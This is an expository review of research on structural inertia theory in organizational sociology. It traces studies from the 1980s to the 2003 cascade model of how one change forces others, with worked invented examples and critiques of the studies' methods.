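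Kelly and Amburgey also added up each organization's changes, so a change made fifteen years earlier counted as much as one made the month before. Hannan and Freeman had not said how to model the effect, and Kelly and Amburgey assumed that disruption accumulates with each change. If a change instead resets the clock, the added risk of failure fades over time. In the earlier invented example of a clock reset, the death rate averaged over the twenty years after the change is only about 1.8 times its old level. The ranges for adding products and selling subsidiaries include an effect of that size, but the ranges for cutting back and diversifying do not.

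The airlines are a poor test of the clock reset for another reason. Young airlines were no more likely to fail than old ones, once the model accounted for size and the other factors. If new airlines face no extra risk, returning an old airline to the risk of a new one would not make it more likely to fail. Kelly and Amburgey advised caution about this finding because they lacked information on airlines founded between 1914 and 1925. Larger airlines were less likely to fail, with each doubling of assets lowering the death rate by about 11 percent.

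Kelly and Amburgey suggested that change may have done so little harm because airlines that change often develop routines for changing, and so disrupt their work less each time. This would be hard to reconcile with the 1984 theory, in which frequent reorganization lowers reliability. The study cannot confirm this explanation because it used a cumulative count of changes, which treats each change as having the same effect.

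### Savings and loan associations in California

Heather Haveman studied savings and loan associations, for which staying the same had become dangerous. They took short-term deposits and used the money to make fixed-rate home loans that lasted decades. When interest rates rose steeply around 1980, many associations had to pay depositors more than their old mortgages earned. Congress passed laws in 1980 and 1982 that let them make other kinds of loans and investments.

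In *Between a Rock and a Hard Place* (1992), Haveman measured how far California associations diversified out of their traditional business, treating each new market separately. Most of these changes improved financial performance, and one harmed it. Three of the changes lowered the rate of failure. Change could help so soon partly because consumer loans run for a few years rather than thirty, so an association that moved into them could raise its rates much sooner when deposits became more expensive.

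Haveman concluded that core change can help an organization under two conditions. One is that the environment has been transformed, so the old way of working is no longer safe. Suppose, in the clock-reset example, that a shock raises the death rate of firms that keep their old structure from 2 to 6 percent a year, while firms that change start again at a new firm's death rate, which falls to 2 percent over time. Of 100 firms that keep their structure, 74 are still alive after five years, 55 after ten and 30 after twenty. Of 100 firms that change, 70, 60 and 48 are still alive at those points. Firms that change have fewer survivors at first, but more within about eight years.

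Her other condition is that the new activity builds on routines and skills the organization already has. An association that has spent decades judging home mortgages can use much of that knowledge to invest in securities backed by mortgages. To lend to manufacturers, it would need people who can read a company's accounts and value its machinery. In the 1984 theory's terms, an organization that stays close to what it knows keeps more of its routines and so has fewer of the problems of a new organization.

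The two conditions limit Hannan and Freeman's claim but don't contradict their reasoning, which was about the attempt to change, not the merits of the new structure. But the conditions are easier to recognize in hindsight than in advance. A manager in 1980 could see that interest rates had risen, but not whether they would stay high or whether the association's skills would carry over to a market it had never entered.

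Failure is also hard to interpret in this industry. Regulators in the 1980s often allowed insolvent associations to stay open, so an association's closing date depended partly on how long regulators were willing to wait. Healthier associations may also have found it easier to diversify, in which case their death rate would have been somewhat lower even without diversifying.

Kelly and Amburgey, who had seen a 1990 draft of Haveman's study, described its results differently. They reported that three core changes raised the probability of failure and five had no effect, much as in Toronto. Either the estimates changed before publication or Kelly and Amburgey misread their direction. Their summary makes the savings and loan study look like partial support for the theory, but the published article is the best-known early evidence that core change can improve survival.

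### What counts as a change?

In a 1990 study of Finnish newspapers, Anne Miner, Terry Amburgey and Timothy Stearns argued that ties to other organizations can protect an organization from failure when it transforms itself. For example, a newspaper with a wealthy backer could lose readers for a year after changing its format and still pay its printers, while an independent one might close. If so, the effect of a change depends partly on who else has a stake in the organization's survival, which a list of core features does not include.

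Research on wineries raised a more basic difficulty, which is that changes that look alike in the records can have different purposes. *Cosmetic, Speculative, and Adaptive Organizational-Change in the Wine Industry* (Delacroix and Swaminathan, 1991), whose title reflects this distinction, followed California wineries from 1946 to 1984 and recorded two forms of diversification along with purchases and sales of land. A winery may buy a vineyard to control the quality of its grapes, which changes how it makes wine, or because it expects the price of land to rise, which may not affect its winemaking at all. *Relationship between Organizational Change and Failure in the Wine Industry* (Stoeberl, Parker and Joo, 1998) repeated the design with wineries in Missouri, when researchers were still divided over whether change is adaptive or disruptive.

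The table lists the early results together with the class to which researchers assigned each change.

| Study | Change | Core or peripheral | Death rate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singh, House and Tucker (1986) | Sponsor | Core | Higher |
| Singh, House and Tucker (1986) | Service area | Core | Higher |
| Singh, House and Tucker (1986) | Goals | Core | No clear effect |
| Singh, House and Tucker (1986) | Structure | Core for Kelly and Amburgey, peripheral for Singh and Lumsden | No clear effect |
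| Singh and colleagues (companion paper) | Chief executive | Peripheral | Lower |
| Kelly and Amburgey | Range of products, subsidiaries | Core | No clear effect |
| Kelly and Amburgey | Merger with another airline | Peripheral | No clear effect |
| Haveman (1992) | Entry into new markets | Core | Lower for three kinds |

Some of these classifications are odd if the core is supposed to contain the changes that disrupt an organization most. Kelly and Amburgey treated a merger between two airlines as peripheral because the merged company still does the same kind of business, but they treated an airline's parent company buying a hotel as a core change because it alters the company's strategy. Yet the merging airlines have to combine their crews, schedules and maintenance, while the hotel purchase may leave the airline's daily work untouched. Hannan and Freeman's list allows the hotel purchase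 to count as core, since it defines the core by how an organization obtains support and resources, but their explanation of why change raises the risk of failure depends on disrupted routines.

The early tests also covered little of that list of core features. Changes to product ranges, subsidiaries and lending markets all belong to the fourth feature, marketing strategy. So do the two changes that proved dangerous in Toronto, if a sponsor counts as a source of resources. Only the Toronto study examined a change of goals, and it found no increase in failure. None of the studies isolated a change in core technology, and Kelly and Amburgey called for research on goals, authority and technology. By 1992 researchers had therefore tested mainly whether changing markets and sources of support is dangerous, and the answer varied from one population to another.

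## 1993 to 2000: separating the shock of change from the value of the new state

In their airline study, Kelly and Amburgey could not tell whether the effect of a change wore off over time, as it should if a change resets the clock. Two years later, they and William Barnett took the timing of changes into account in *Resetting the Clock: The Dynamics of Organizational Change and Failure* (Amburgey, Kelly and Barnett, 1993), which analysed 1,011 Finnish newspapers over 193 years.

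### Finnish newspapers

The study covers the same period as *Suomen sanomalehdistön bibliografia 1771-1963* (Kaarna and Winter, 1965), a national bibliography that probably supplied the data. The bibliography's list of abbreviations includes the number of issues a week or month and the names of political parties. With such entries, a researcher can date a weekly paper's move to three issues a week and see how long the paper lasted afterwards. The study examined changes in publication frequency, among other features. A weekly that becomes a daily needs more reporters, more press time and a different kind of reader, so the change affects both its core technology and its marketing strategy.

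Amburgey and colleagues found that a newspaper's death rate jumped immediately after a change and then declined over time. Hannan and Freeman's clock reset predicts this pattern, but none of the earlier tests had found it.

Researchers usually look for this pattern with two variables, as Beck, Brüderl and Woywode (2002), in *The Causes and Consequences of Organizational Change*, explain. One is an indicator D that switches from 0 to 1 when the organization changes. The other is a clock u that counts the years since then. A simple version of the model is

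ln r = (other factors) + bD + cu,

where r is the death rate and u stays at 0 until the change. If b is positive and c is negative, the death rate is multiplied by e^b at the moment of change and returns to its old level after b/|c| years. With invented values of b = 0.69 and c = −0.14 per year, the rate doubles at once, is back to normal after about five years and is half its old level after ten.

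Survival takes longer to recover than the death rate does. After five years, the newspapers that changed are no longer dying faster than the others, but fewer of them are left. In this example, their number of survivors catches up only after a little more than eleven years.

One weakness of the model is that a straight line never levels off. By year twenty, the model puts the death rate at about an eighth of its old level, and it is hard to believe that a change in publishing schedule makes a newspaper eight times safer. The estimates are most useful for the first years after a change, when there are enough newspapers to observe.

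An immediate jump in the death rate supports Hannan and Freeman's fourth theorem. To support the clock reset as well, the jump must bring an old newspaper to about the death rate of a new one. The jump should therefore be larger for older newspapers, because their death rates have fallen further, and an equal jump at every age would count against the reset. In the earlier invented example of a clock reset, the death rate of a two-year-old organization rises from about 0.075 to 0.12 a year, or 1.6 times. At age twenty it rises from 0.020 to 0.12, or about six times. Amburgey and colleagues found that the effects of a change did depend on the newspaper's age when it made the change.

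The result has another possible explanation. A newspaper that is losing subscribers may publish fewer issues as a last resort and close a year later anyway. Such newspapers would die soon after the change, and the survivors would be those that had not been in much trouble. The death rate after a change would then start high and fall, even if changing did no harm. Bibliographies don't record profits, so a researcher relying on them alone cannot easily tell whether the change raised the risk of failure or the newspaper was already failing when it changed.

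### Momentum

Amburgey and colleagues also found that a newspaper that had just made one type of change, such as altering its schedule, was more likely to make the same type of change again, and that this effect, too, faded with time. Kelly and Amburgey had reported this momentum among airlines, but not how it changed over time.

According to Beck and colleagues, the usual explanation is that people become more competent and confident at a kind of change by carrying it out. Amburgey and colleagues concluded more generally that the forces that make organizations inert also make them more malleable over time. Routines can explain both the inertia and the malleability, because staff get better at the work they repeat, and they also learn how to move a newspaper from one schedule to another by doing it.

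Momentum also appeared among American radio stations. *Patterns of competition*, Henrich Greve's study of how a new music format spread, found that stations that had recently changed format or owner were much more likely to adopt the new one. The practice explanation doesn't fit the ownership result well, because a new owner has not practised changing that station's format. A sale may weaken old habits, or the buyer may have bought the station to change it.

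Other studies found momentum among wineries and social movement organizations. But Beck and colleagues doubted that one change causes the next, and later statistical work addressed their challenge.

If momentum is real, many organizations will make a second change while they are still recovering from the first. The second change could reset the clock, returning the extra risk to its starting value, or it could add its own extra risk to whatever remains from the first. The table uses the earlier invented example, in which the basic death rate is 0.02 a year and a change adds 0.10, which fades by about a quarter each year.

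| Changes over twenty years | Alive out of 100, clock reset | Alive out of 100, risks add up |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67 | 67 |
| One, at the start | 48 | 48 |
| Two, two years apart | 41 | 34 |
| Two, ten years apart | 36 | 35 |

If each change resets the clock, an organization that must make two changes is better off making them close together. A second change two years after the first undoes a recovery that is not quite half complete, while one ten years later undoes a recovery that is almost complete. If the risks from the two changes instead add up, the timing makes almost no difference.

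Momentum raises the risk of failure much more if it doesn't stop. In this example, the death rate of an organization that changes every two years stays close to that of a new one, and only 15 out of 100 such organizations survive for twenty years. The calculation assumes that every change is equally disruptive. If organizations learn from practice, as Kelly and Amburgey had suggested, later changes would be less disruptive and more organizations would survive.

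### Process and content

Amburgey and colleagues described change as both adaptive and disruptive. In their review of the field, *Modeling Internal Organizational-Change*, Barnett and Carroll (1995) proposed studying the two sides separately. They distinguished the process of change (how it happens) from its content (what is different afterwards).

Haveman, Russo and Meyer (2001), in *Organizational Environments in Flux*, describe the two effects. The process effect comes from moving people and money from normal work to reorganizing, and from having to learn new routines and build new relations with customers and suppliers. Haveman and colleagues expect it to be harmful. The content effect comes from fitting the environment better or worse than before. It can be good or bad, depending on the luck and skill of those who choose and carry out the change.

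Suppose, with invented numbers, that the yearly death rates of newspapers in some country are as follows.

| | Long settled in this form | Switched to this form recently |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly | 10% | 15% |
| Daily | 4% | 6% |

Switching multiplies a newspaper's death rate by 1.5, whichever form it ends up in (the process effect). Being a daily instead of a weekly multiplies the death rate by 0.4 (the content effect).

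Becoming a daily can make a weekly newspaper less likely to fail, even though the change itself temporarily adds risk. A researcher will find a death rate of 6 percent among weeklies that became dailies and 10 percent among those that stayed weekly. Comparing only these two groups hides the risk of changing, which appears when the new dailies are compared with old dailies, whose death rate is only 4 percent.

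The error can also make change look more dangerous than it is. Dailies that become weeklies have a death rate of 15 percent, against 4 percent for those that remain dailies, but most of the difference comes from the disadvantages of being a weekly.

A study that combines both kinds of switch can miss the effect of switching. Suppose nine out of ten switches are from weekly to daily. The average death rate after a switch is then 6.9 percent. If the newspapers that don't switch are half weeklies and half dailies, their average is 7 percent. The researcher would report that change has no effect, although every switch raised the risk of failure by half compared with settled newspapers of the same kind. Some of the early findings of "no clear effect" could have arisen this way.

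Leaving out the process effect also distorts estimates of the content effect. If half of all dailies have switched recently and no weeklies have, the average death rate is 5 percent for dailies and 10 percent for weeklies. A daily then seems half as likely to fail as a weekly, but a settled daily is actually 0.4 times as likely to fail as a settled weekly.

To separate the effect of changing from the effect of the new form, a regression has to include the organization's form at each moment, whether it has changed, and how long ago. The data also have to include organizations that have been in the new form for a long time. If a newspaper is the first in its country to give up paper and publish by radio, nobody can tell whether its later troubles come from the move or from radio being a bad way to publish a newspaper. Larsen and Lomi note that even with a comparison group, it is difficult to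 hold the content of a change constant while estimating the effect of the process.

The distinction changes what counts as evidence against inertia theory. According to Beck and colleagues, Hannan and Freeman thought that in a very uncertain world, it is essentially random whether an effort to adapt later proves valuable. If so, content effects average out to zero and only the harmful process effect remains, so organizations that change should fail more often overall. If managers choose better than chance, content effects are good on average and may outweigh the process effect. A finding that change improves survival would then contradict Hannan and Freeman's view of managers' foresight but not their claim that reorganizing disrupts an organization.

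Managers can find it hard to foresee which new state will be better. Haveman and colleagues give the example of the break-up of the American telephone company AT&T in the early 1980s. AT&T kept its long-distance business, equipment manufacturing and research, while seven new regional companies took over local service. In 1983 two prominent participants in the legal proceedings argued in a journal that AT&T had come out ahead. About eighteen months later they explained in the same journal how state regulators had unexpectedly blocked plans to raise local rates, and it was becoming clear that the regional companies would do better. Both knew the industry unusually well and still misjudged the content effect. This is only one case, and Haveman and colleagues chose it because the forecast failed.

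Managers may need less foresight when conditions change so much that the old structure is clearly failing. In 1982 California ended a review process that had protected existing hospitals from new competitors, and encouraged hospitals to compete on price. Meanwhile, the federal government began to pay hospitals a fixed amount for each diagnosis instead of covering their costs. A hospital that kept its old way of working now had less money to do it with. Haveman and colleagues argued that such shocks make the content effect of a core change more likely to be good, much as Haveman had found for savings and loan associations. They studied both industries and found that moving into new lines of business and replacing the chief executive affected later financial performance, and that timing also mattered, particularly for a new chief executive.

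The framework can make the theory too easy to defend, because its supporters can blame the process of change when an organization fails afterward and credit the content when it thrives. To avoid this, researchers have to measure the content effect using organizations other than the ones that changed, or specify in advance how fast the process effect should fade.

### Radio stations and regression toward the mean

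Greve (1999), in *The effect of core change on performance*, studied American radio stations that changed format between 1984 and 1992. Stations change format, for example from country music to rock, usually to attract a different audience. This counts as a core change because it alters the station's marketing strategy. Greve measured each station's share of the local audience, which shows damage long before a station closes.

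Audience shares raise a statistical problem that also affects studies of failure. A station's share depends partly on lasting features, such as its signal and presenters, and partly on luck, such as a rival's bad season. A station with an unusually low share has probably had bad luck as well as lasting weaknesses, and the bad luck is unlikely to repeat. Its share will therefore tend to rise even if its managers do nothing, an effect called regression toward the mean.

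Suppose the average share is 5 percent and a station normally keeps 80 percent of its distance from the average from one year to the next. Stations with a share of 2 percent that keep their format will average 2.6 percent the next year. If a group of similar stations changes format and reaches 2.4 percent, it ends up 0.2 points below the stations that kept theirs. Its managers will still see a rise of 0.4 points and think the change worked.

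A simple before-and-after comparison makes change look better than it is if mostly weak stations change, and worse if mostly strong ones do, because the strong stations' shares would have fallen anyway.

Greve tested for this and took account of recent criticism of how researchers studied change. He found that changing format lowered a station's share, as inertia theory predicts, but the effect depended on the station's size and earlier performance. Change could help stations that were doing badly and harm large, successful ones.

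This pattern may arise because a format change harms a station through disruption and also removes much of what made it different from the average. A strong station loses more because it gives up a loyal audience, while a weak one gives up only an unpopular programme. In the table, which continues the invented example, a station that changes format keeps only 40 percent of its distance from the average and loses a further 0.6 points to disruption.

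| Share before | Next year, same format | Next year, new format | Effect of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2.6% | 3.2% | +0.6 points |
| 5% | 5.0% | 4.4% | −0.6 points |
| 9% | 8.2% | 6.0% | −2.2 points |

With these values, a station gains from changing only if its share is below 3.5 percent. All stations suffer the same disruption, but the weakest start with such a small share that they still gain.

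This may explain some of the disagreement between earlier studies. If mostly weak organizations changed in one industry and mostly strong ones changed in another, change could look helpful in the first and harmful in the second, even if the process effect were the same in both. A radio station can change its music while keeping its transmitter and licence, so the disruption may be smaller than in a hospital or a bank. Greve's results concern audiences, and a station can lose listeners for years without closing.

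### Colleges and social movement organizations

Kraatz and Zajac (1996), in *Exploring the limits of the new institutionalism*, examined changes that should have been especially dangerous. They followed 631 private liberal arts colleges in the United States from 1971 to 1986. The colleges traditionally offered a general education in subjects such as history, literature and mathematics, but during these years many added vocational and professional programmes, against the standards of their field.

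Kraatz and Zajac found that when colleges meant to give a general education started to train students for particular jobs, the new programmes did not harm enrolment or survival and often improved them. This was so even though such a change departs from a college's stated goals and so puts its claim to public support at risk. The change may also require different teachers and attract different students.

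Kraatz and Zajac also found that changes in what students wanted and in local economic and demographic conditions strongly predicted which colleges changed. The colleges generally did not copy their most prestigious competitors, and as a group they became more varied over time. Kraatz and Zajac concluded that sociologists were probably underestimating how much organizations adapt to practical demands.

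They mainly argued against neoinstitutional theory, which holds that organizations follow the expectations of their field to keep its approval. But their results also count against a broad reading of inertia theory, in which any change to the core is likely to shorten an organization's life. The results are weaker evidence against a harmful process effect. Students wanted vocational courses, so the content effect was probably good, and it may have outweighed any disruption. The disruption may also have been small. A college can open a business programme without changing how its history department teaches, so it can keep most of its old routines while it builds new ones.

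Debra Minkoff's 1999 study of social movement organizations had a different result. Minkoff (1995) had classified African American organizations by their strategy. Some, including the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People, challenged institutions. Others, including the National Urban League, provided their own constituency with services such as job training, welfare referral or scholarships. A group that moved from challenging institutions to providing services would have to explain to its supporters why it had stopped doing what they joined it for. It might also need different staff and donors.

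Beck and colleagues list Minkoff's 1999 study both among those that found a harmful short-term effect of change and among those that found momentum. Like the Finnish newspapers, the organizations Minkoff studied therefore seem to have been at higher risk just after changing and more likely to change again.

The colleges and the movement organizations may differ in who pays for them. A college that loses the respect of other colleges can still fill its classrooms with students who like its new courses. A movement organization depends on supporters of its cause, and a new strategy may drive them away before the organization finds others. In the early Toronto studies, voluntary organizations that changed their sponsors failed more often, which fits this explanation. But the studies were not designed to test it, and colleges and movement organizations differ in many other ways.

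### How independent were the reviewers?

Barnett and Carroll called the evidence on the causes and consequences of change "fragmentary and occasionally contradictory". They thought models that included both the process and the content of change had the best chance of resolving the contradictions. Both had a stake in the subject, since Barnett had co-written the newspaper study and Carroll had been publishing with Hannan and Freeman since 1983.

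In 2000, Carroll and Hannan published *The Demography of Corporations and Industries*, a book on the whole field. Other sociologists thought highly enough of it to give it the American Sociological Association's Max Weber Award, which Hannan lists in his curriculum vitae (2011). But the book's assessment of inertia theory came from Hannan, one of the theory's two founders, and Carroll, a long-standing collaborator.

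The wider field was also close-knit. *Organizational Ecology: Past, Present, and Future Directions* (Amburgey and Rao, 1996) looked back at three collections of ecological research. Most contributors to the first, which Carroll edited in 1988, were sociologists, and many were students of Hannan or Freeman. Most of its empirical studies used the same kind of statistical model, and the researchers had begun to settle on the same computer program. This made results easier to compare, but a weakness in the method could affect many studies at once. By 1994, more than two-thirds of the contributors to the third collection had worked in other fields, including economics and strategic management. Amburgey co-wrote both the airline and the newspaper studies, so he too was describing a field he worked in.

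Beck and colleagues, who worked at German universities, had less reason to defend the theory. They agreed with Barnett and Carroll that separating the process of change from its content had greatly improved the quality of results, but thought important inconsistencies remained. The table shows how they sorted six studies by the short-term effect of change.

| Short-term effect | Studies |
|---|---|
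| Harmful | Finnish newspapers (1993), social movement organizations (1999), bicycle makers (2000) |
| The opposite | California wineries (1991), carmakers (1996), Missouri wineries (1998) |

The evidence may not be evenly balanced, even though there are three studies on each side. The two winery studies share a design, so a flaw in it could affect both. The studies also cover very different changes, from a newspaper's schedule to a winery's land.

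Researchers in the field published results that went against the theory despite their close ties. Carroll co-wrote the 1996 study of carmakers, which Beck and colleagues count among the contrary findings. Amburgey and Kelly found no clear effect of change on the survival of airlines, but two years later they found that change harmed the survival of newspapers.

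## 2003: a model of how one change forces others

By 2003, researchers testing structural inertia theory had treated a wide range of features as core, from a newspaper's schedule to an airline's subsidiaries. That year, in *Cascading Organizational Change*, Hannan, Pólos and Carroll partly blamed this on the 1984 list of four core features. They called the list, which Hannan had co-written, "ad hoc and underdeveloped" and replaced it with a test based on structure, in which a unit is central to the extent that changing it forces changes elsewhere in the organization.

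Hannan and colleagues called the series of forced changes a cascade. They noted that politics, questions of identity and slow feedback from experience also delay change, but they modelled only the connections between units.

### How a cascade starts

In this theory, an organization's architecture is its set of formal rules about which units exist, who has authority over whom, how accounts are kept and how people are paid. The theory covers only rules that the organization enforces with strong sanctions. When one unit changes a rule, another unit's existing practice may break the new rule. Suppose a hospital's finance department starts requiring the cost of each patient, but the wards record only the cost of each day. The wards have to change their records, and then the pharmacy, which sends its bills in the wards' old format, has to change too.

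Hannan and colleagues' main example is General Motors, which adopted a decentralized structure in 1920. Alfred Sloan, who later ran the company, wrote in 1963 that nobody could have deduced from the plan what the divisions would decide for themselves and what the centre would coordinate. The company worked this out over time, and had to revise its product policy, financial policy and ways of coordinating the divisions to match the new structure.

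Cascades can grow long because each unit solves only its own problem. In the model, a unit with a violation takes the first change as given, looks for a simple fix nearby and stops when it finds one, even if that fix creates a problem for the next unit. Cancelling the original change might be easier for everyone, but constraints often run in one direction, so the pharmacy can adapt to the finance department's rule but cannot repeal it.

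A change may trigger rules that nobody remembers. Many rules have the form "if A, then B", and as long as A never happens, everyone complies without doing anything. Hannan and colleagues use the term "hidden code" for a rule that has been inactive for so long that people have forgotten it. For example, a hospital may have an old rule that any ward with private patients must have a senior doctor on site overnight. If the hospital has had no private patients for thirty years, an observer could not learn the rule by watching the staff work. When a new director opens private rooms, the rule applies, and the rosters and doctors' contracts have to change.

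### Counting the forced changes

The model starts with a table, or matrix, R, that has a row and a column for every unit. The entry in row i and column j is 1 if unit i directly constrains unit j, and 0 otherwise. Multiplying R by itself gives the number of two-step paths between units, multiplying by R again gives the number of three-step paths, and so on.

The next ingredient is the probability p that a change in one unit puts a unit directly below it in violation. A tightly coupled organization has a high p and a loosely coupled one a low p. For a change to travel along a path of k steps, every step has to succeed, which happens with probability p^k. The centrality of unit u is the sum over all paths that start there:

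c(u) = p × (number of one-step paths) + p² × (number of two-step paths) + p³ × (number of three-step paths) + …

Hannan and colleagues adapted this formula from the sociologist Bonacich's 1987 measure of power in networks. They prove that c(u) is the average number of violations that a change in unit u will cause.

Each violation takes time to fix. The average time, which they call viscosity, is high in an organization that moves like honey and low in one that moves like water. The expected total reorganization time is then

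viscosity × c(u).

The paper illustrates centrality with three ways of connecting three units. The table uses invented values (p = 0.5 and a viscosity of six months) to show what happens when unit 1 makes a change.

| Design | Direct constraints | Centrality of unit 1 | Value | Expected total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star | 1 on 2, 1 on 3 | 2p | 1.00 | 6 months |
| Chain | 1 on 2, 2 on 3 | p + p² | 0.75 | 4.5 months |
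| Non-hierarchical | 1 on 2, 1 on 3, 2 on 3 | p + p + p² | 1.25 | 7.5 months |

The total adds up each unit's time, so two units that each spend six months adjusting count as twelve months even if they adjust at the same time. In the non-hierarchical design, unit 3 answers to two others and may have to adjust twice, once to unit 1's change and once to unit 2's response. Hannan and colleagues assume that two overlapping adjustments take as long as they would separately.

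According to the paper, the top unit of a star is less central than the top unit of a chain. The formula gives the opposite result whenever p is below 1, because the star's top unit has a centrality of 2p and the chain's has the smaller value p + p². The star's value is larger because unit 1's change reaches unit 3 directly in a star, but only through unit 2 in a chain.

The sentence may reflect an intuition about calendar time. Suppose each adjustment lasts six months. If every change is certain to force the next, a star finishes in six months because its two lower units adjust in parallel, while a chain takes twelve. With p = 0.5, the expected time is 4.5 months in both designs, and the chain takes longer on average only if p is above 0.5.

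The chain is also more intricate than the star, because its middle unit can start a cascade, whereas neither of the star's lower units can. The paper defines intricacy as the average centrality of an organization's units. Intricacy multiplied by viscosity gives the expected total reorganization time when every unit is equally likely to make the first change. In the example, this is 2 months for the star, 2.5 for the chain and 3.5 for the non-hierarchical design.

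The paper's main theorems are about intricacy, so the mistaken sentence does not affect them, but it does show how much the results depend on where changes start. Hannan and colleagues concede that it might seem more natural for units near the top to start more changes, and say that their theorems would still hold in modified form. But if all changes started at the top, the star would again need more total time than the chain, and ranking organizations by intricacy would put these two in the wrong order.

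In all three designs, the constraints run in only one direction. The formula also works when units constrain each other, as a hospital's surgeons and anaesthetists do, and the expected total time can then rise very steeply with p. If three units all constrain one another and viscosity is six months, the expected total is 9 months for p = 0.3, 24 months for p = 0.4 and 54 months for p = 0.45. At p = 0.5, each forced change forces one more on average. Every cascade would still end, but a few would last so long that the expected total is infinite. A manager of such an organization could shorten its reorganizations a great deal by making its units slightly less dependent on one another.

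### Which changes are now dangerous?

The structural test classifies some changes as core that were previously considered peripheral. In 1984 Hannan and Freeman expected that organizations could redraw their charts and reporting lines fairly safely. Under the new theory, changing reporting lines is dangerous if many other rules depend on them. It also treats a change on the 1984 core list as harmless if it requires no other changes.

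The model helps with the odd classifications in the airline study. The study counted a merger between two airlines as peripheral, but a merger should cause a long cascade of other changes. It counted buying a hotel as core, though an airline that buys a hotel and leaves it alone may cause almost no further changes.

But the new test becomes circular if a researcher waits to see how many changes follow and then calls the first one central, because any disastrous reorganization will then appear to have started in a central unit. To avoid this, the researcher has to map the constraints and estimate p before the change.

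### From reorganization to failure

In the 1984 theory, reorganizing is dangerous because it makes an organization less reliable, whereas in the 2003 model the danger comes from missed opportunities. People busy rewriting rules neglect customers and let production slip. Hannan and colleagues cite the chief executive of Hewlett-Packard, who told staff before the company spun off Agilent Technologies that they had to "keep the plane flying". He was alluding to early pilots who crashed because they fixated on a warning light.

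Suppose, with invented numbers, that an organization with three units gets twelve good opportunities a year, four per unit, and that a unit is 30 percentage points more likely to miss an opportunity while it is reorganizing. The non-hierarchical design, with 7.5 months (0.625 years) of total reorganization time, would then miss an extra 4 × 0.3 × 0.625 = 0.75 opportunities on average. The star would miss an extra 0.6 and the chain an extra 0.45.

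The paper marks which steps of the argument are causal claims, which are simplifications that later work should relax, and which follow from the others.

| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| p is the same for every pair of connected units | Simplification |
| Each violation takes the same time to fix on average | Simplification |
| Every unit is equally likely to make the first change | Simplification |
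| Expected total reorganization time is viscosity times intricacy | Derived |
| A unit is more likely to miss an opportunity while it reorganizes | Assumed causal claim |
| Missed opportunities increase with viscosity times intricacy | Derived |
| An organization that misses more opportunities gains fewer resources | Assumed causal claim |
| An organization with fewer resources has a higher death rate | Assumed causal claim |
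| The added death rate from a change increases with viscosity times intricacy | Derived |

The model's causal claims are rules that normally hold but allow exceptions. Kamps had found it hard to express "usually" in first-order logic, and Hannan and colleagues avoided this problem by using a logic in which a more specific rule can override a general one.

The 2003 paper also claims to derive something the 1984 theory only assumed, that the death rate rises the longer a reorganization lasts. It argues that resources decline during a reorganization and that the death rate rises as resources fall. But the premises establish only that a reorganizing organization gains fewer resources than it otherwise would. In a fast-growing market, it could miss many opportunities and still end the year richer than it began, in which case its death rate would fall. The derivation needs the further premise that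 reorganizing organizations lose resources.

General Motors seems to have been in such a market. Hannan and colleagues ask why it survived and later dominated if cascades are so dangerous. Sloan thought the company would have ended up in a different position if competitors such as Henry Ford had not made large mistakes of their own. Hannan and colleagues infer from this that the main carmakers were probably all going through painful reorganizations at once, so none gained much on the others. They offer no evidence about the rivals' reorganizations, and the rapid growth of the car market may be enough to explain the company's success. The decentralized structure may also have been much better than the old one. The model cannot represent that possibility because it covers the process effect of a change and leaves out the content effect.

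### Why leaders start changes that do harm

In companion work, the same three theorists argued that managers start long, damaging cascades because they often cannot see how the units of their organization depend on one another. The theorists called this opacity. In the model, leaders have their own version of the matrix R, in which the row of an opaque unit contains only zeros. Leaders know that the unit exists, but not which other units it constrains.

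Suppose the head of the three-unit chain knows that unit 1 constrains unit 2 but not that unit 2 constrains unit 3. She expects 0.5 violations and three months of reorganization, but the correct figures are 0.75 and 4.5 months. The theory also assumes that an unforeseen violation takes longer to fix, because nobody could plan for it or start on it early. If the unforeseen violation takes twelve months to fix instead of six, the expected total rises to six months, twice her estimate. If she would accept up to four months of reorganization to get the new structure, she will go ahead with a change that she would have rejected if she had known about all the connections.

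Because of opacity, leaders in this model may miss real connections but never imagine false ones, so they can underestimate the cost of a change but cannot overestimate it. Real managers may also overestimate it. *Age-Related Structural Inertia* lists reasons why people prefer existing arrangements, including that they like what is familiar, expect to be less competent in a new job and fear they will regret not objecting. How these errors affect the number of harmful changes organizations undertake depends on which errors are larger and who makes the decision.

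The companion work adds opposition from the organization's culture, which slows each adjustment. This opposition is measured by asperity, the share of officially permitted arrangements that members' norms rule out. Many people at the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's, for instance, objected on principle when managers wanted to relax a limit on the ratio between the highest and lowest pay. In *The evolution of inertia*, Hannan and colleagues derived that selection within a population favours inertia more strongly where organizations are intricate and opaque, but less strongly where asperity is high, even though asperity also prolongs reorganization.

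Xerox is one of two companies the theorists use to illustrate opacity. In 1999 it cut its billing centres from 36 to three while moving 15,000 sales staff from regional teams to industry teams. Billing errors multiplied, and sales staff spent their time correcting them instead of getting to know their new customers. Within 18 months the chief executive had lost his job. During this period Xerox also faced strong new competitors for its most expensive copiers, so the reorganization may explain only part of the losses.

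Their longer example is Barings, the British merchant bank that went bankrupt in 1995 after its trader Nick Leeson lost huge sums in Singapore. The bank was merging its securities business into the parent company, and it was unclear whether Leeson answered to his local manager or to a product manager elsewhere. Inspectors appointed by Singapore's government blamed the confusion partly on the reorganization. But Leeson also settled his own trades, which let him hide losses and would have been dangerous in a stable bank too. The theorists considered both 1986 and 1990 as the start of the reorganization and preferred 1986. That makes the reorganization nearly ten years long, so almost anything that went wrong at the bank would count as happening during it.

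Parker and van Witteloostuijn's *Reorganizational Proliferation* explores what happens when such managers keep trying to correct their organization's course. The managers weigh the immediate cost of a reorganization against the expected benefit of a better fit, but ignore the further changes it will cause. Each reorganization then leads to another, unless it was too small to matter or so drastic that it used up the organization's capacity for change. The model produces anything from complete standstill to erratic, never-ending reorganization, depending on how hard managers push and how strongly the organization resists.

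In Parker and van Witteloostuijn's model, managers may reorganize again because the last attempt left problems they had not foreseen. This could explain the momentum among airlines and newspapers without assuming that organizations learn from practice. The result comes from mathematics and simulation, so it shows that the process is possible but not how common it is.

### Has anyone measured intricacy or viscosity?

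To test the model directly, researchers would need to know, for many organizations, which units constrained which others before a change, how long each unit then took to adjust, and whether the organization survived. Hannan and colleagues acknowledge that existing studies don't provide these data. A typical study follows one kind of change across an industry, such as a new basic design among bicycle makers, and doesn't record the changes that come after it. Researchers therefore can't tell when the reorganization ended, or even whether the recorded change was the first in its cascade.

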